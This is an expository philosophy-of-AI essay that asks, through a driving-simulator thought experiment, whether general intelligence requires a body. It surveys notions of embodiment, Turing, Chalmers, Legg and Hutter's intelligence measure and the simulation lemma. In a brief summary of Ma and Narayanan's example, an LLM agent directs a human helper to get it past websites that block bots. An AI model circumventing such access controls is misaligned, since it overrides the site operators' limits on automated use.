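# Is general intelligence possible without a body? The argument from simulator games to real vehicles

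## The argument and the question it is meant to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do the full range of tasks humans can. Researchers disagree on whether such a system would need a body. Some hold that intelligence grows out of moving in the world and handling things. Others treat it as information processing that could run on any suitable computer. One argument that a body is unnecessary starts from driving and flying simulators.

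Suppose a program plays a realistic driving game. Many times a second, it receives the picture on the screen and sends back three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. It keeps to its lane, slows for bends and brakes when another car pulls out. Someone then disconnects it from the game and connects it to a car with a camera behind the windscreen and motors on the steering column and pedals. The program now receives pictures of a real road and still sends numbers for steering, throttle and brake. If the car stays on the road, software that has only ever played a game is driving a real car through traffic without any change to its code.

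The case is hypothetical in this pure form, but developers of self-driving cars already use the racing simulator TORCS and the commercial game Grand Theft Auto V, according to Communications of the ACM, because simulation packs months or years of driving into minutes. The argument, however, requires moving a finished game player into a real vehicle, which goes well beyond using a game during development.

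### The five premises

The program plays the game by closed-loop control, which means that its actions change what it senses next, and what it senses guides its next action. If it steers left, the road swings to the right in the next picture, and its next command depends on that picture. A recording of someone else's perfect lap, replayed into the steering, would look just as skilful until a tyre slipped or another car appeared. Then the car would leave the road, because the recorded commands don't depend on the picture. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) includes a perception-action loop in its definition of an agent.

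The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed so far. If $o_t$ is the picture at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is the command it sends, the policy $\pi$ gives $a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. The earlier pictures matter because a single picture does not show how fast the car ahead is approaching. The interface is the set of inputs a system receives and outputs it can send, regardless of what it is connected to. Here the inputs are pictures of a certain size and the outputs are three numbers. The whole argument depends on the fact that nothing in the formula for $\pi$ refers to a game or to a car.

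No single author is known to have set the argument out in full, so the wording below is a reconstruction. Call it the game-to-vehicle argument:

1. Playing a realistic driving or flying simulator is closed-loop control.
2. Engineers can connect a real vehicle to the player through the same interface.
3. The simulator responds to commands enough like the world that the player's policy still works in the vehicle.
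4. The player has no body.
5. What holds for driving holds for the rest of general intelligence.

Therefore general intelligence needs no body.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the player could drive a real car. Premise 4 turns this into the claim that something without a body already had the ability to act in the world. "Already" matters because, once the cable connects the program to the car, a critic can say that the car is now its body and that its success on the road therefore proves nothing about systems without bodies. A defender of the argument must reply that the program had the ability before it was connected and that the car only gave it a chance to use that ability, much as a person who has sold their car can still drive.

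Some of the premises are more secure than others. The claim that playing is closed-loop control is close to a plain description. Whether the simulator responds enough like the world is an empirical question. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the differences between the two that make a policy trained in one perform worse in the other. Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks, because the player has been steering a simulated car all along, which some people would count as a kind of body. The step from driving to everything else is the largest. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this kind of step as the first of four fallacies in AI research: assuming that a machine's success at a narrow task lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

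The closest published argument is Ma and Narayanan's, though its reasoning is different. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They then argue that an agent in a purely digital environment could have all four, provided it has grounding, the connection that makes its internal symbols refer to things outside it. Their example is a language model (a neural network trained mainly to predict text) that browses the internet with software tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but only on the agent's instructions.

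That story involves no vehicle, and Ma and Narayanan explicitly say that intelligence does not require physical intuition. The game-to-vehicle argument makes a stronger claim, that a system without a body can have physical competence as well. It also avoids the human helper in their example, who a critic could say serves as the system's hands.

### What counts as general

Definitions of AGI fall into two families. The narrower one covers all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this wording because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) excludes such tasks deliberately. Its tests cover abilities that well-educated people commonly have, but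 not motor skills or touch, because the aim is to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 framework in which physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for it to count as general.

The broader family of definitions covers everything a human can do, including physical work. An early example is the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists among proposed definitions of AGI. To pass, a machine has to go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. The roboticist Rodney Brooks includes driving, saying that an AGI with human-level capabilities ought to handle a car at least as well as a person does. More recent work gives the broad notion a separate name. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical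 AGI" for a system that must act effectively across tasks, environments and different machine bodies, and must learn new skills without a redesign for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) requires human-level proficiency at open-ended tasks in the real world, and places the systems of its time between levels 1 and 2 on a five-level scale. It also defines embodied AGI as the intersection of AGI and embodied AI, which implies that AGI without a body is at least conceivable, since otherwise the word "embodied" would add nothing.

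Choosing between the families of definitions involves value judgments. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, so leaving them out of a definition means ranking the mental above the physical.

What the game-to-vehicle argument has to prove depends on the definition of general intelligence. Under the cognitive definition, the tasks need not include driving, and the question is whether thinking depends on a body. Under the broad definition, someone could object that a program in a data centre is not general because it cannot carry a box upstairs. The cable answers this objection if "able to" means "would succeed once connected to suitable machinery", since the program may then have the ability without owning the machinery. The program lacks the ability if the phrase means "can do it now, as it stands". People who disagree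 about AGI and bodies sometimes disagree only about what "able to" means.

### Three ways of needing a body

*Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, an online essay, reports a question an OpenAI employee asked during a car ride: is embodied AI "required for AGI or is it enough to be digital?" "Required" can mean two different things here, and people often use it for a third, weaker claim.

If having a body is a constitutive requirement for intelligence, it is part of what being intelligent is, and a bodiless intelligence is impossible in principle. A single coherent case of one, even imaginary, would refute this. Chalmers (2024) takes this approach in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. He begins with a system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one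 is two and later proving that there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing incoherent in this, then works through theories that might expose a hidden contradiction. One is the thesis that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes, but he says the evidence makes it much more plausible that only some thinking does.

Chalmers calls his own arguments far from conclusive, and they concern thought, which is less than general intelligence. His pure thinker could reason about logic, causes and scientific hypotheses, but he grants that it could not fully grasp concepts such as *red*, or perhaps *walking* and *dancing*. Under the broad definition of AGI, that is a serious gap. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) reaches a similar position with a shorter argument. It holds that nobody can understand human intelligence without the human body, but that a general notion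 of intelligence should leave room for agents with other bodies or none. This is more a recommendation about how to use the word "intelligence" than a discovery about minds.

A weaker, causal requirement is that a system can acquire intelligence only through a body, even if it could later do without one. Only an actual general intelligence that gained its abilities without a body at any stage would refute this, not an imaginary one. Chalmers's paper illustrates the difference between the two requirements. He thinks it very likely that a human with no working senses from birth would never come to think, given standard biology and today's medicine, but he still holds that a thinker without senses is possible.

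Viviane Clay, an embodied AI researcher at the University of Osnabrück, gave the usual evidence for the causal view when she told Quanta Magazine that there is no proof of any intelligence "that is not learning through interacting with the world". (The article is about agents that explore simulated homes, so the interaction does not have to be physical.) *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes a similar observation, that the only agreed examples of intelligence are animals and people, all of which have bodies, and hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for creating generally intelligent agents. Ma and Narayanan answer that this does not show that an intelligent agent must be a living organism. Their logic is right, because every agreed example evolved on one planet, and evolution could only produce living organisms. Still, refuting the hypothesis requires a counterexample, and language models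 are not a clear one, because they learned from text written by people with bodies, which Chalmers describes as an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

The mildest claim is that a body is useful in practice because it makes intelligence easier or cheaper to build or demonstrate, though other routes exist. This claim would be false if systems with bodies learned no faster, cost no less and produced no more convincing results than systems without them. Many people who reject both requirements accept this claim. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, and that experience through a body may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition.

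The driving case counts more against some of these claims than others. If the player has no body and can drive, then skilled control of a vehicle does not require a body, and the constitutive claim fails for that skill. Whether the case also counts against the causal claim depends on how the player learned, because hours of practice with a simulated car may be just the kind of bodily experience that a defender of the claim has in mind. The case does not count against the claim that a body is useful in practice, since a body could speed up learning even if a program managed without one.

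### Turing's two routes

The choice between building a body and skipping it is as old as the field. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that was not published until 1970. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks recounts that Turing considered replacing a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". The computer would be immense, so it would control the robot from a distance. The driving example has the same arrangement, with the controller in one place, the vehicle in another and a signal between them. Turing thought this was "probably" the sure way to a thinking machine, but he put it aside as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do in five fields: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography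 and mathematics. Brooks says that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI's first decade. Turing left out the body for engineering convenience and did not claim that bodies make no difference.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, left open whether work on machine intelligence should start with abstract tasks or with sensing the world. In the paper's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine. Turing counted it an advantage that this set-up draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, because he did not want to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Yet at the end of the paper he described two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the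 best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

Turing was not worried about the machine's lack of legs and eyes. He thought Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, showed that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Her example is weak evidence about bodiless learners, because she had touch, smell, taste and the sense of her own body, as Chalmers points out, and she was not born deaf or blind.

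According to Mitchell, almost all AI research has assumed that intelligence can in principle be separated from the body, an idea with a long history in philosophy and cognitive science. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated this assumption in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that something much like a digital computer has everything it needs for general intelligent action. Researchers kept the assumption when neural networks later displaced symbolic programs. Mitchell challenges it with findings about people, such as the rich links between the brain structures for thought and those for sensing and movement. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that findings of this kind support the view that human concepts rest on bodily experience, but it seems right to add that they do not show that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent.

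Mitchell compares today's deep networks to a brain in a vat, which passively takes in data and issues instructions. The comparison does not fit a program that plays a driving game, because each of its commands changes the data it receives next. She makes an exception for robots and autonomous vehicles, which have a physical presence, but adds that their physical interactions and feedback have so far been quite limited. Someone who shares that view will not be much impressed when the cable is moved from the game to the car. A camera, a steering motor and two pedals make a very limited body, and driving well with them shows little about what a richer one contributes.

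## What counts as having a body

Premise 4 of the game-to-vehicle argument is that the player has no body. The obvious reason to doubt this is that the simulated car may count as one. Whether it does depends on what "body" means, and people who agree that intelligence needs a body have meant very different things by the word.

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted the meanings researchers had given to "embodiment", the usual technical term for having a body. Five of them specify what a thinking system needs: coupling with an environment, a history of such coupling, a physical body, a body like an organism's, or a living body. The sixth, social embodiment, concerns the role of posture and facial expression in interactions between people, and he left open what sort of body it requires. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, which presents an earlier version of the scheme, Ziemke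 explained how the five are related. Having a physical body and having a history of coupling are both special cases of coupling, but a system can have either without the other. Organism-like bodies are one kind of physical body, and living bodies are organism-like bodies that also have a history of coupling.

### From coupling to living bodies

Structural coupling, the loosest of these notions, comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues turned it into a definition in *On Bots and Bacteria*. A system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can change the state of the other. The environment can be a rock face or a file system. The game player is embodied in this sense, since each picture changes its internal state and each command changes the simulated road scene.

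Quick and colleagues defined a system as embodied if it and its environment can affect each other. A lump of granite in Antarctica meets this definition, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the air. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, objected that every system is coupled to its environment in some sense, so the definition cannot separate things that think from things that don't. Quick and colleagues accepted that coupling alone guarantees nothing interesting, and proposed measuring embodiment by degrees, for instance by the bandwidth of the channels between system and environment, or by the complexity of everything that can pass between them.

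Oddly, the bandwidth measure implies that the player gains no embodiment by moving from the game to a real car. Suppose each of its three numbers can take 256 values (8 bits) and it sends twenty sets a second. Its outgoing channel then carries 3 × 8 × 20 = 480 bits a second in both the game and the car, because premise 2 keeps the interface the same. A measure of the whole interaction might give a different result, since the player's actions can have effects on a real road that no programmer put into a simulated one.

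Riegler gives a stricter definition, which counts a system as embodied if it has "gained competence within the environment in which it has developed". This rules out the granite, and probably any machine that works exactly as its designer specified on the first day. Riegler allowed that computer programs could become embodied if they came about through self-organization rather than explicit design. On his definition, a player that learned by crashing a simulated car many thousands of times therefore has a body in the game, but a player with hand-written rules and identical behaviour does not. Neither has any experience of real roads when an engineer first connects it to a car.

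Pfeifer and Scheier, two robotics researchers whom Ziemke quotes, argued in 1999 that intelligence cannot exist merely as an abstract algorithm and requires a physical body. The real car meets this requirement and the simulated one does not, but chairs and tables meet it too. Brooks's version excludes them by also requiring sensors and motors. Ziemke chose not to list this as a separate notion of embodiment because he found it hard to say exactly what distinguishes sensors and motors from other channels between a system and its surroundings.

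A physical body has to mean the thing a system senses and acts through. If the hardware a program runs on counted, every program would have a body and there would be nothing to argue about. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) considers chatbots disembodied even though they run on racks of machines in data centres. They lack a body confined to one place, through which they perceive and act in continuous time, in a lasting world they share with others like them.

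Some researchers want the body to resemble an organism's, at least in the respects that matter for the task. Ziemke's simplest example is a small wheeled robot built to imitate the way crickets find a mate by sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing it needed to pick out the right frequencies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader claim. He thought a neural network with no up and down, front and back, or inside and outside would almost certainly fail to generalize as people do, so it needed a humanoid robot body. The driving player already meets part of this requirement, since its pictures have an up and a down and its car has a front and a back. But it doesn't address the version of the argument based on human concepts. If people understand "grasping an idea" through grasping objects with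 their hands, a machine without a gripper, such as a car, could hardly be expected to understand the phrase.

The most restrictive notion limits cognition to living bodies. Maturana and Varela called organisms autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own components and so maintain their own organization. A machine is allopoietic, because other processes make its parts and its operation produces something other than itself. Decades earlier, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll had drawn a similar line between a watch, whose parts are made first and then joined, and a newt, which grows outward from a single cell. Ziemke says that cars and robots fail this test. He includes robots whose body plans evolved inside a computer, because people still assembled their bodies from parts.

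Ziemke gave this notion more space than the others because it came from his own earlier work, but he acknowledged that it includes every living thing, even bacteria, and so doesn't explain what makes human or higher-animal cognition interesting. It also doesn't exclude machines permanently, since he left open the possibility that self-repairing materials might one day yield an artificial system that maintains itself. The definition doesn't address the separate question of why being alive might matter to a mind.

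### Embodied software and glamour muscles

The case for calling software embodied goes back to the 1990s, when programs that roamed networks and file systems were new. In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) argued that a system without a body in the usual physical sense can be intelligent if it is an autonomous agent coupled with its environment. He defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time to pursue its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. Franklin and Graesser (1996) had proposed a formal definition in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* to distinguish software agents from ordinary programs.

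One of Franklin's examples, a program called Sumpy, lived in a UNIX file system. It wandered from directory to directory, compressed some files, backed up others and put itself to sleep when the computer was busy. Another, Virtual Mattie, sensed only incoming email and sent out seminar announcements. A thermostat also counts. Its whole environment is a temperature, and its single built-in drive is to keep that temperature within a range. A payroll program doesn't count, because the person who runs it does the acting. Franklin remarked that when someone drives an automobile, only the driver acts. On his account, the player in the game-to-vehicle argument is an agent before anyone connects it to a real car, and the car is something it acts with.

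Nicholas Kushmerick's article "Software Agents and Their Bodies", also from 1997, extended the notion of a body to programs on the internet. Quick and colleagues thought his work illustrated how hard it is to apply lessons from the material world to software without one definition that fits both. Their own test case was Phenomorph, a program that moved between web pages much as the bacterium *E. coli* moves through water. The bacterium swims straight when it meets nutrients and tumbles in a random direction when it doesn't. In Phenomorph, keywords took the place of nutrients and hyperlinks the place of swimming. They planned to connect the same kind of system to a physical environment afterwards, the same step from software to the physical world as in the game-to-vehicle argument. When they wrote, Phenomorph could not yet find its way to the information on the web.

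Researchers never fully agreed on what counts as having a body. Oren Etzioni, in *Intelligence without Robots*, recommended operating systems and databases as real environments for AI research. But Chandrasekharan and Esfandiari (2000), in *Software Agents and Situatedness*, denied that software agents are embodied and found that designers could not directly apply lessons from mobile robots to software agents, or the reverse.

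Franklin separated being embodied from having a physical body so that software could count as embodied. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) make the same separation in *Glamour muscles*, but use it to exclude most robots. In their view, merely having a body or moving it adds nothing special. A robot maps inputs to outputs by rules, as an image classifier does. It chooses some of its inputs by moving, but they think this improves efficiency at most, because a program could learn the same causes and effects from enough of the right recordings. Real embodiment, they argue, is a continual negotiation over what the body is, what it can do and whether it survives. The "glamour muscles" of the title are machines that copy the look of a living body without this negotiation.

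Their everyday example is a phone. Its owner can program it to send increasingly urgent warnings as the battery runs down, but nothing is at stake for the phone, which works just as well when someone charges it the next day. Their example of real embodiment is a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Metal threads grew in a chemical solution, and Pask supplied the current for growth only to threads whose output responded to sound. The device developed a sensitivity to vibration that nobody had designed into it. A classifier, by contrast, will never start to sense temperature, even if temperature would help it classify. They conclude that a program unable to move through space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

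Premise 2 keeps the interface fixed. If the sound of the tyres would help on ice, the player can't start listening to it unless an engineer adds a microphone and retrains the player. By Beaulieu and Kriegman's test, the connected player therefore can't be embodied, because the test rules out the fixed interface that makes the connection possible.

Their standard may be too high for an individual to meet. A human adult does not acquire a new sense either, even if it would be useful. Adults do heal, feed themselves and adjust to injury, and the player does none of these, so a weaker contrast remains. But their argument is mainly about what should be called "embodiment". Pask's device shows that matter can acquire a sense without a design for one, but it does not settle whether a machine with fixed senses must be less intelligent.

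### Eight hard cases

Some examples count as having a body under one notion but not under another. In the table, a physical body is one that the system senses and acts through, so the computer it runs on does not count.

| Case | Coupling | History of coupling | Physical body | Organism-like body | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | If it learned by playing | No | No | No |
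| Model that only answers questions | Barely | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Agent working on the internet | Yes | If it learned there | No | No | No |
| Player controlling a game character or car | Yes | If it learned by playing | No | No | No |
| The same player driving a real car by radio | Yes | Not with roads, at first | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Person with near-total paralysis | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
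| Distant brain in "Where Am I?" | Yes, by radio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A physical body isn't enough for intelligence, since a thermostat has one and a chess program doesn't. Franklin's definition easily covers the thermostat and the internet agent. The chess program is harder for him to classify because each move changes the position it will face next, but one could say that the person who wants to win is acting and the program is their instrument, as he says of expert systems.

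The question-answering model interacts with the world very little. A question changes its state and its answer affects a reader, but if the exchange ends there, nothing it does affects what it receives later. In a longer conversation, its earlier answers become part of its input. It is doubtful that the model has a history of interaction, because the text it learned from never responded to anything it did, although later rounds of training, in which people or programs score its answers, come closer. Shanahan adds that the computation can stop for any length of time between one fragment of a word and the next without changing the answer. A child catching a ball can't be paused like that, and the ball would keep moving if she were. A player in a simulator that waits for each command can be paused as the chatbot can, but a player driving a real car has to keep up with events.

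A paralysed person who can answer only by blinking yes or no, once a second, sends one bit a second, against the player's 480, yet she may be composing a book. A measure of embodiment based on bandwidth can therefore be a poor guide to minds. Her case is also evidence against any claim that thought depends on being able to move now, but not against the claim that she needed a moving body to learn to think.

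The last case is from a 1978 story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Surgeons remove the narrator's brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston, connected by radio to every nerve it used to serve. His body goes to Tulsa to work on a buried warhead, and he sees, walks and talks there as before. He is inclined to say that he is where his body is. Then the radio links fail, and he finds himself disembodied in Houston. Most readers accept that he had a body until the links failed, even though it was hundreds of kilometres from his brain.

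If so, distance doesn't stop a program in a data centre from having a physical body while it drives a car by radio. The program gains that body when it connects and loses it when the signal drops. This helps the argument, because the player then had no physical body while it was only playing. The narrator's case helps less, because he grew up in an ordinary body before the operation. His ability to go on thinking in the vat is therefore no evidence that a mind could develop there.

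Beaulieu and Kriegman's test matches the last column for all eight cases. The two could differ on other cases, because the test would count a stationary program as having a body if the program had to maintain and rebuild itself to survive.

### The simulated car as a body

The table gives the chess program and the game player the same entries, but they differ in a way that Shanahan's description of what a chatbot lacks makes clear. A driving game has a lasting, spatially extended world containing one confined object that the player sees from and acts through. The chess program controls sixteen pieces, but it sees from none of them and has no position on the board. The game player therefore has, in addition to coupling, what people usually call a virtual body. Shanahan lists virtual embodiment as a form of embodiment, alongside the robotic kind and separate from the central case of a single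 living organism.

A defender of premise 4 could reply that the simulated car isn't real, and so can't be a body. Chalmers disputes the claim that it isn't real. In "The Virtual and the Real" (2017) and *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, with real effects on one another and on the people who use them. The simulated car is a data structure, and when a steering command changes it, the program uses the new values to draw the next picture. Chalmers doesn't conclude that a virtual car is a car. He holds that some virtual things are genuine examples of their kind, such as a virtual calculator, which really calculates, but that others, such as a virtual kitten, are not.

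Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman replied in 2019 that virtual objects are better understood as fictions. On their account the data and images are real, but they are props in a game of make-believe, as a doll is a real object that a child pretends is a baby. The player's car would then be fictional, like the baby.

The dispute matters less to premise 4 than it seems to, because both sides accept that something real in the computer takes in the steering commands and determines the next picture. They disagree about whether that thing is the car. Premise 4 depends instead on whether "body" is a word like "calculator" or a word like "kitten". If a body is whatever gives a system a place to perceive and act from, the data structure counts as one, whether or not one calls the car fictional. But no data structure is a body, even if it is real, if a body must have weight or a metabolism. Chalmers's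 realism removes a bad reason for dismissing virtual bodies, but it doesn't show that the player has the kind of body that Pfeifer and Scheier, or Maturana and Varela, meant.

### The dilemma about premise 4

If coupling or a virtual body is enough to count as having a body, premise 4 is false. The player had a body all along, and connecting the player to a vehicle gave it another. The argument then includes no bodiless system, so it can't show that a bodiless intelligence is possible. It can show at most that the body need not be physical.

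If only a living body counts, premise 4 is true, but the car isn't a body either. The player still has no body on the motorway, so connecting it to the car doesn't give it what it lacked in the game. A safe drive would prove that driving doesn't require a living body, but someone who thinks general intelligence requires one can accept that. Ziemke expected robots to become powerful tools for modelling cognition, but denied that they could have minds of their own with the technology of 2001. More skilful robots would not have changed his view, because his objection wasn't about skill.

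If a physical body is one that a system senses and acts through, the player has none while it learns and plays, and gains one when the cable connects it to the car. Premise 4 should therefore be that the player has no physical body when it acquires its skill. The conclusion then narrows to the claim that general intelligence needs no physical body. This version of the argument can fail, since the car may leave the road. Pfeifer and Scheier oppose it, as does anyone who thinks that machines must learn in the physical world from the start.

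Those opponents can still argue that intelligence requires some body, physical or virtual. A player trained in a simulated car is no counterexample to that claim. A counterexample would have to be a system that became generally capable with no viewpoint and nothing to steer, and a model trained on text is a closer candidate than any driver. But opponents who accept virtual bodies concede a good deal in practice, because a virtual body is software, and a laboratory that needs only virtual bodies can train its systems without building a robot.

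## Why the same controller could work in a game and in the world

Practice in a virtual body helps with a real vehicle only if the skill transfers. Premises 1 and 2 of the game-to-vehicle argument are easy to defend, so premise 3 needs the most support.

### One model for the game and the road

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Its standard model has two parts, an agent and an environment, which take turns sending each other signals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a very general version. The environment starts by sending an observation, such as a picture of the road, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going. The agent responds with an action. The environment then sends a new observation and reward, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the cycle repeats.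 The result is a history, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots$

Two functions fully describe the interaction between agent and environment. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after a given history, and the environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each new observation and reward. Legg and Hutter don't specify what implements either function, so the agent could be a program or a person at a keyboard.

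They also point out that control engineers use this model under different names. They call the agent a controller and the environment a "plant", which can be a boiler or an aircraft. This supports premise 1, since playing a driving game and driving a car have the same structure. But playing chess also has that structure, as does playing the driving game badly, so premise 1 is true but implies little about skill.

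Premise 2 depends on what input the player receives. Some game-playing programs read the exact position of every car from the game's memory, which no camera on a real road supplies. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, an agent that avoids this problem because it gets only the picture a human player would see. Its successor, SIMA 2, plays *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and other commercial games, according to Google DeepMind (2026). An engineer could replace the game picture with one from a camera.

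If the player needs exact positions, the engineer would have to add software that estimates them from camera pictures. The signals would then have the right format, but the estimates would contain errors that the game never produced. Premise 2 would still hold, but the errors would be a problem for premise 3.

### A measure of intelligence with no body in it

Legg and Hutter use the model to define intelligence itself. They wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and "disembodied systems such as chat-bots", and proposed

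$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose response probabilities a computer could calculate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. An agent scores well if it collects a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

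The formula has no term for a body or for any particular sense or limb. Any system that receives and sends information has a score, whether its outputs move a wheel or print a word. The formula does require an environment that responds, so every agent with a score is embodied in the loosest sense, in that it is coupled to its environment. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without acting on anything, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

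A critic who considers a body part of intelligence will reply that the formula leaves it out. That's fair, because a definition is not evidence that intelligence can exist without a body. But the critic then has to either name a kind of success that bodiless agents can't have or say that intelligence is something other than success. Legg and Hutter reject the second option. They would accept an enormous table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it worked well enough across environments, and they set aside whether it understands anything.

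The measure also shows that driving proves little about general intelligence. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score because it excels in one complex environment but fails in nearly all others. A program that can only drive would also score very low.

Hutter's AIXI, at the other extreme, is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones that fit its history. It has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) nevertheless warns against riding in a vehicle driven by AIXI, because agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can do better here. It also says that Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving.

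How much each environment should count is disputed. $K$ is the length of a program for a chosen computer, the reference machine, and changing the machine makes some environments simpler and others more complex. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for reasonable machines. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks it matters a great deal. He cites *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), in which Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that dependence on the machine undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that motivates the weights. These criticisms affect how agents rank but give no reason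 to add a body to the definition.

### If the responses are identical

Suppose the real car responds to every command, after every history, with exactly the same probabilities as the game. The player must then behave identically in both. To see why, leave out the rewards, which a player that has finished learning no longer needs, and write the probability of a short history as a product:

$$P(o_1 a_1 o_2 a_2) = \mu(o_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid o_1)\,\mu(o_2 \mid o_1 a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid o_1 a_1 o_2).$$

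The $\pi$ factors are the same in the game and on the road because the player is the same. The $\mu$ factors are the same by assumption. So the products are equal for a history of any length. If the player has a 99% chance of going an hour in the game without seeing a picture of a crash, it has the same chance on the road. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same construction, in which a policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history.

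In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which wins half the time. If a computer generates the results with the same probabilities, that guess is still the best and wins just as often, so the player needs no new skill to switch between real and simulated coins.

The game has to match the world only for histories that can occur with this policy. A game can get the physics of driving off a cliff wrong without affecting a controller that never goes near one.

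However, the result covers only the pictures and commands that cross the interface. If the car clips a cyclist outside the camera's view, these may be identical to those in a game where nobody was there, so the player would behave the same even though the outcomes differ. To judge whether the drive succeeded, we have to compare the whole situation on the road with the one in the game, including what the player can't see.

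### If the responses are only similar

No game matches the road exactly, so it matters how much a small mismatch can reduce performance. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 in work on how programs should explore. For a fixed policy, the lemma gives a bound on this reduction.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, calculated by the same rule in the game and on the road. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts $g^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $g$ is slightly below 1. The policy's value is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, which can't exceed $1/(1-g)$. Let $e$ be the total-variation error per step, the largest difference between the probabilities that the game and the road give to any event at the next step. Then the policy's value on the road differs from its value in the game by at most

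$$\frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}.$$

This follows from comparing two runs of the player, one in the game and one on the road, with chance events matched as closely as possible. At each step, the runs stay together with probability at least $1-e$, so they are still together after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^t$. While together, they receive the same reward. In the worst case, once they separate, the player receives a reward of 1 at every step in the game and 0 on the road. The expected loss is then at most $\sum_t g^t\,(1-(1-e)^t)$. Since $1-(1-e)^t$ is at most $te$, the loss is at most $e\sum_t t\,g^t$, which equals $ge/(1-g)^2$.

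With $g = 0.99$, the largest possible value is 100. If the error is 0.001, the loss is at most 9.9, so a player that scores 95 in the game will score at least 85.1 on the road. If the error is 0.01, the loss can be as high as 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

That second figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof overcounts by adding another $e$ of misplaced probability at every step. With $e = 0.01$, it treats the two runs as certain to have separated after a hundred steps, but they are still together with probability at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Using the exact sum gives the bound $1/(1-g) - 1/(1-g(1-e))$, and they prove that no tighter bound is possible from the same information.

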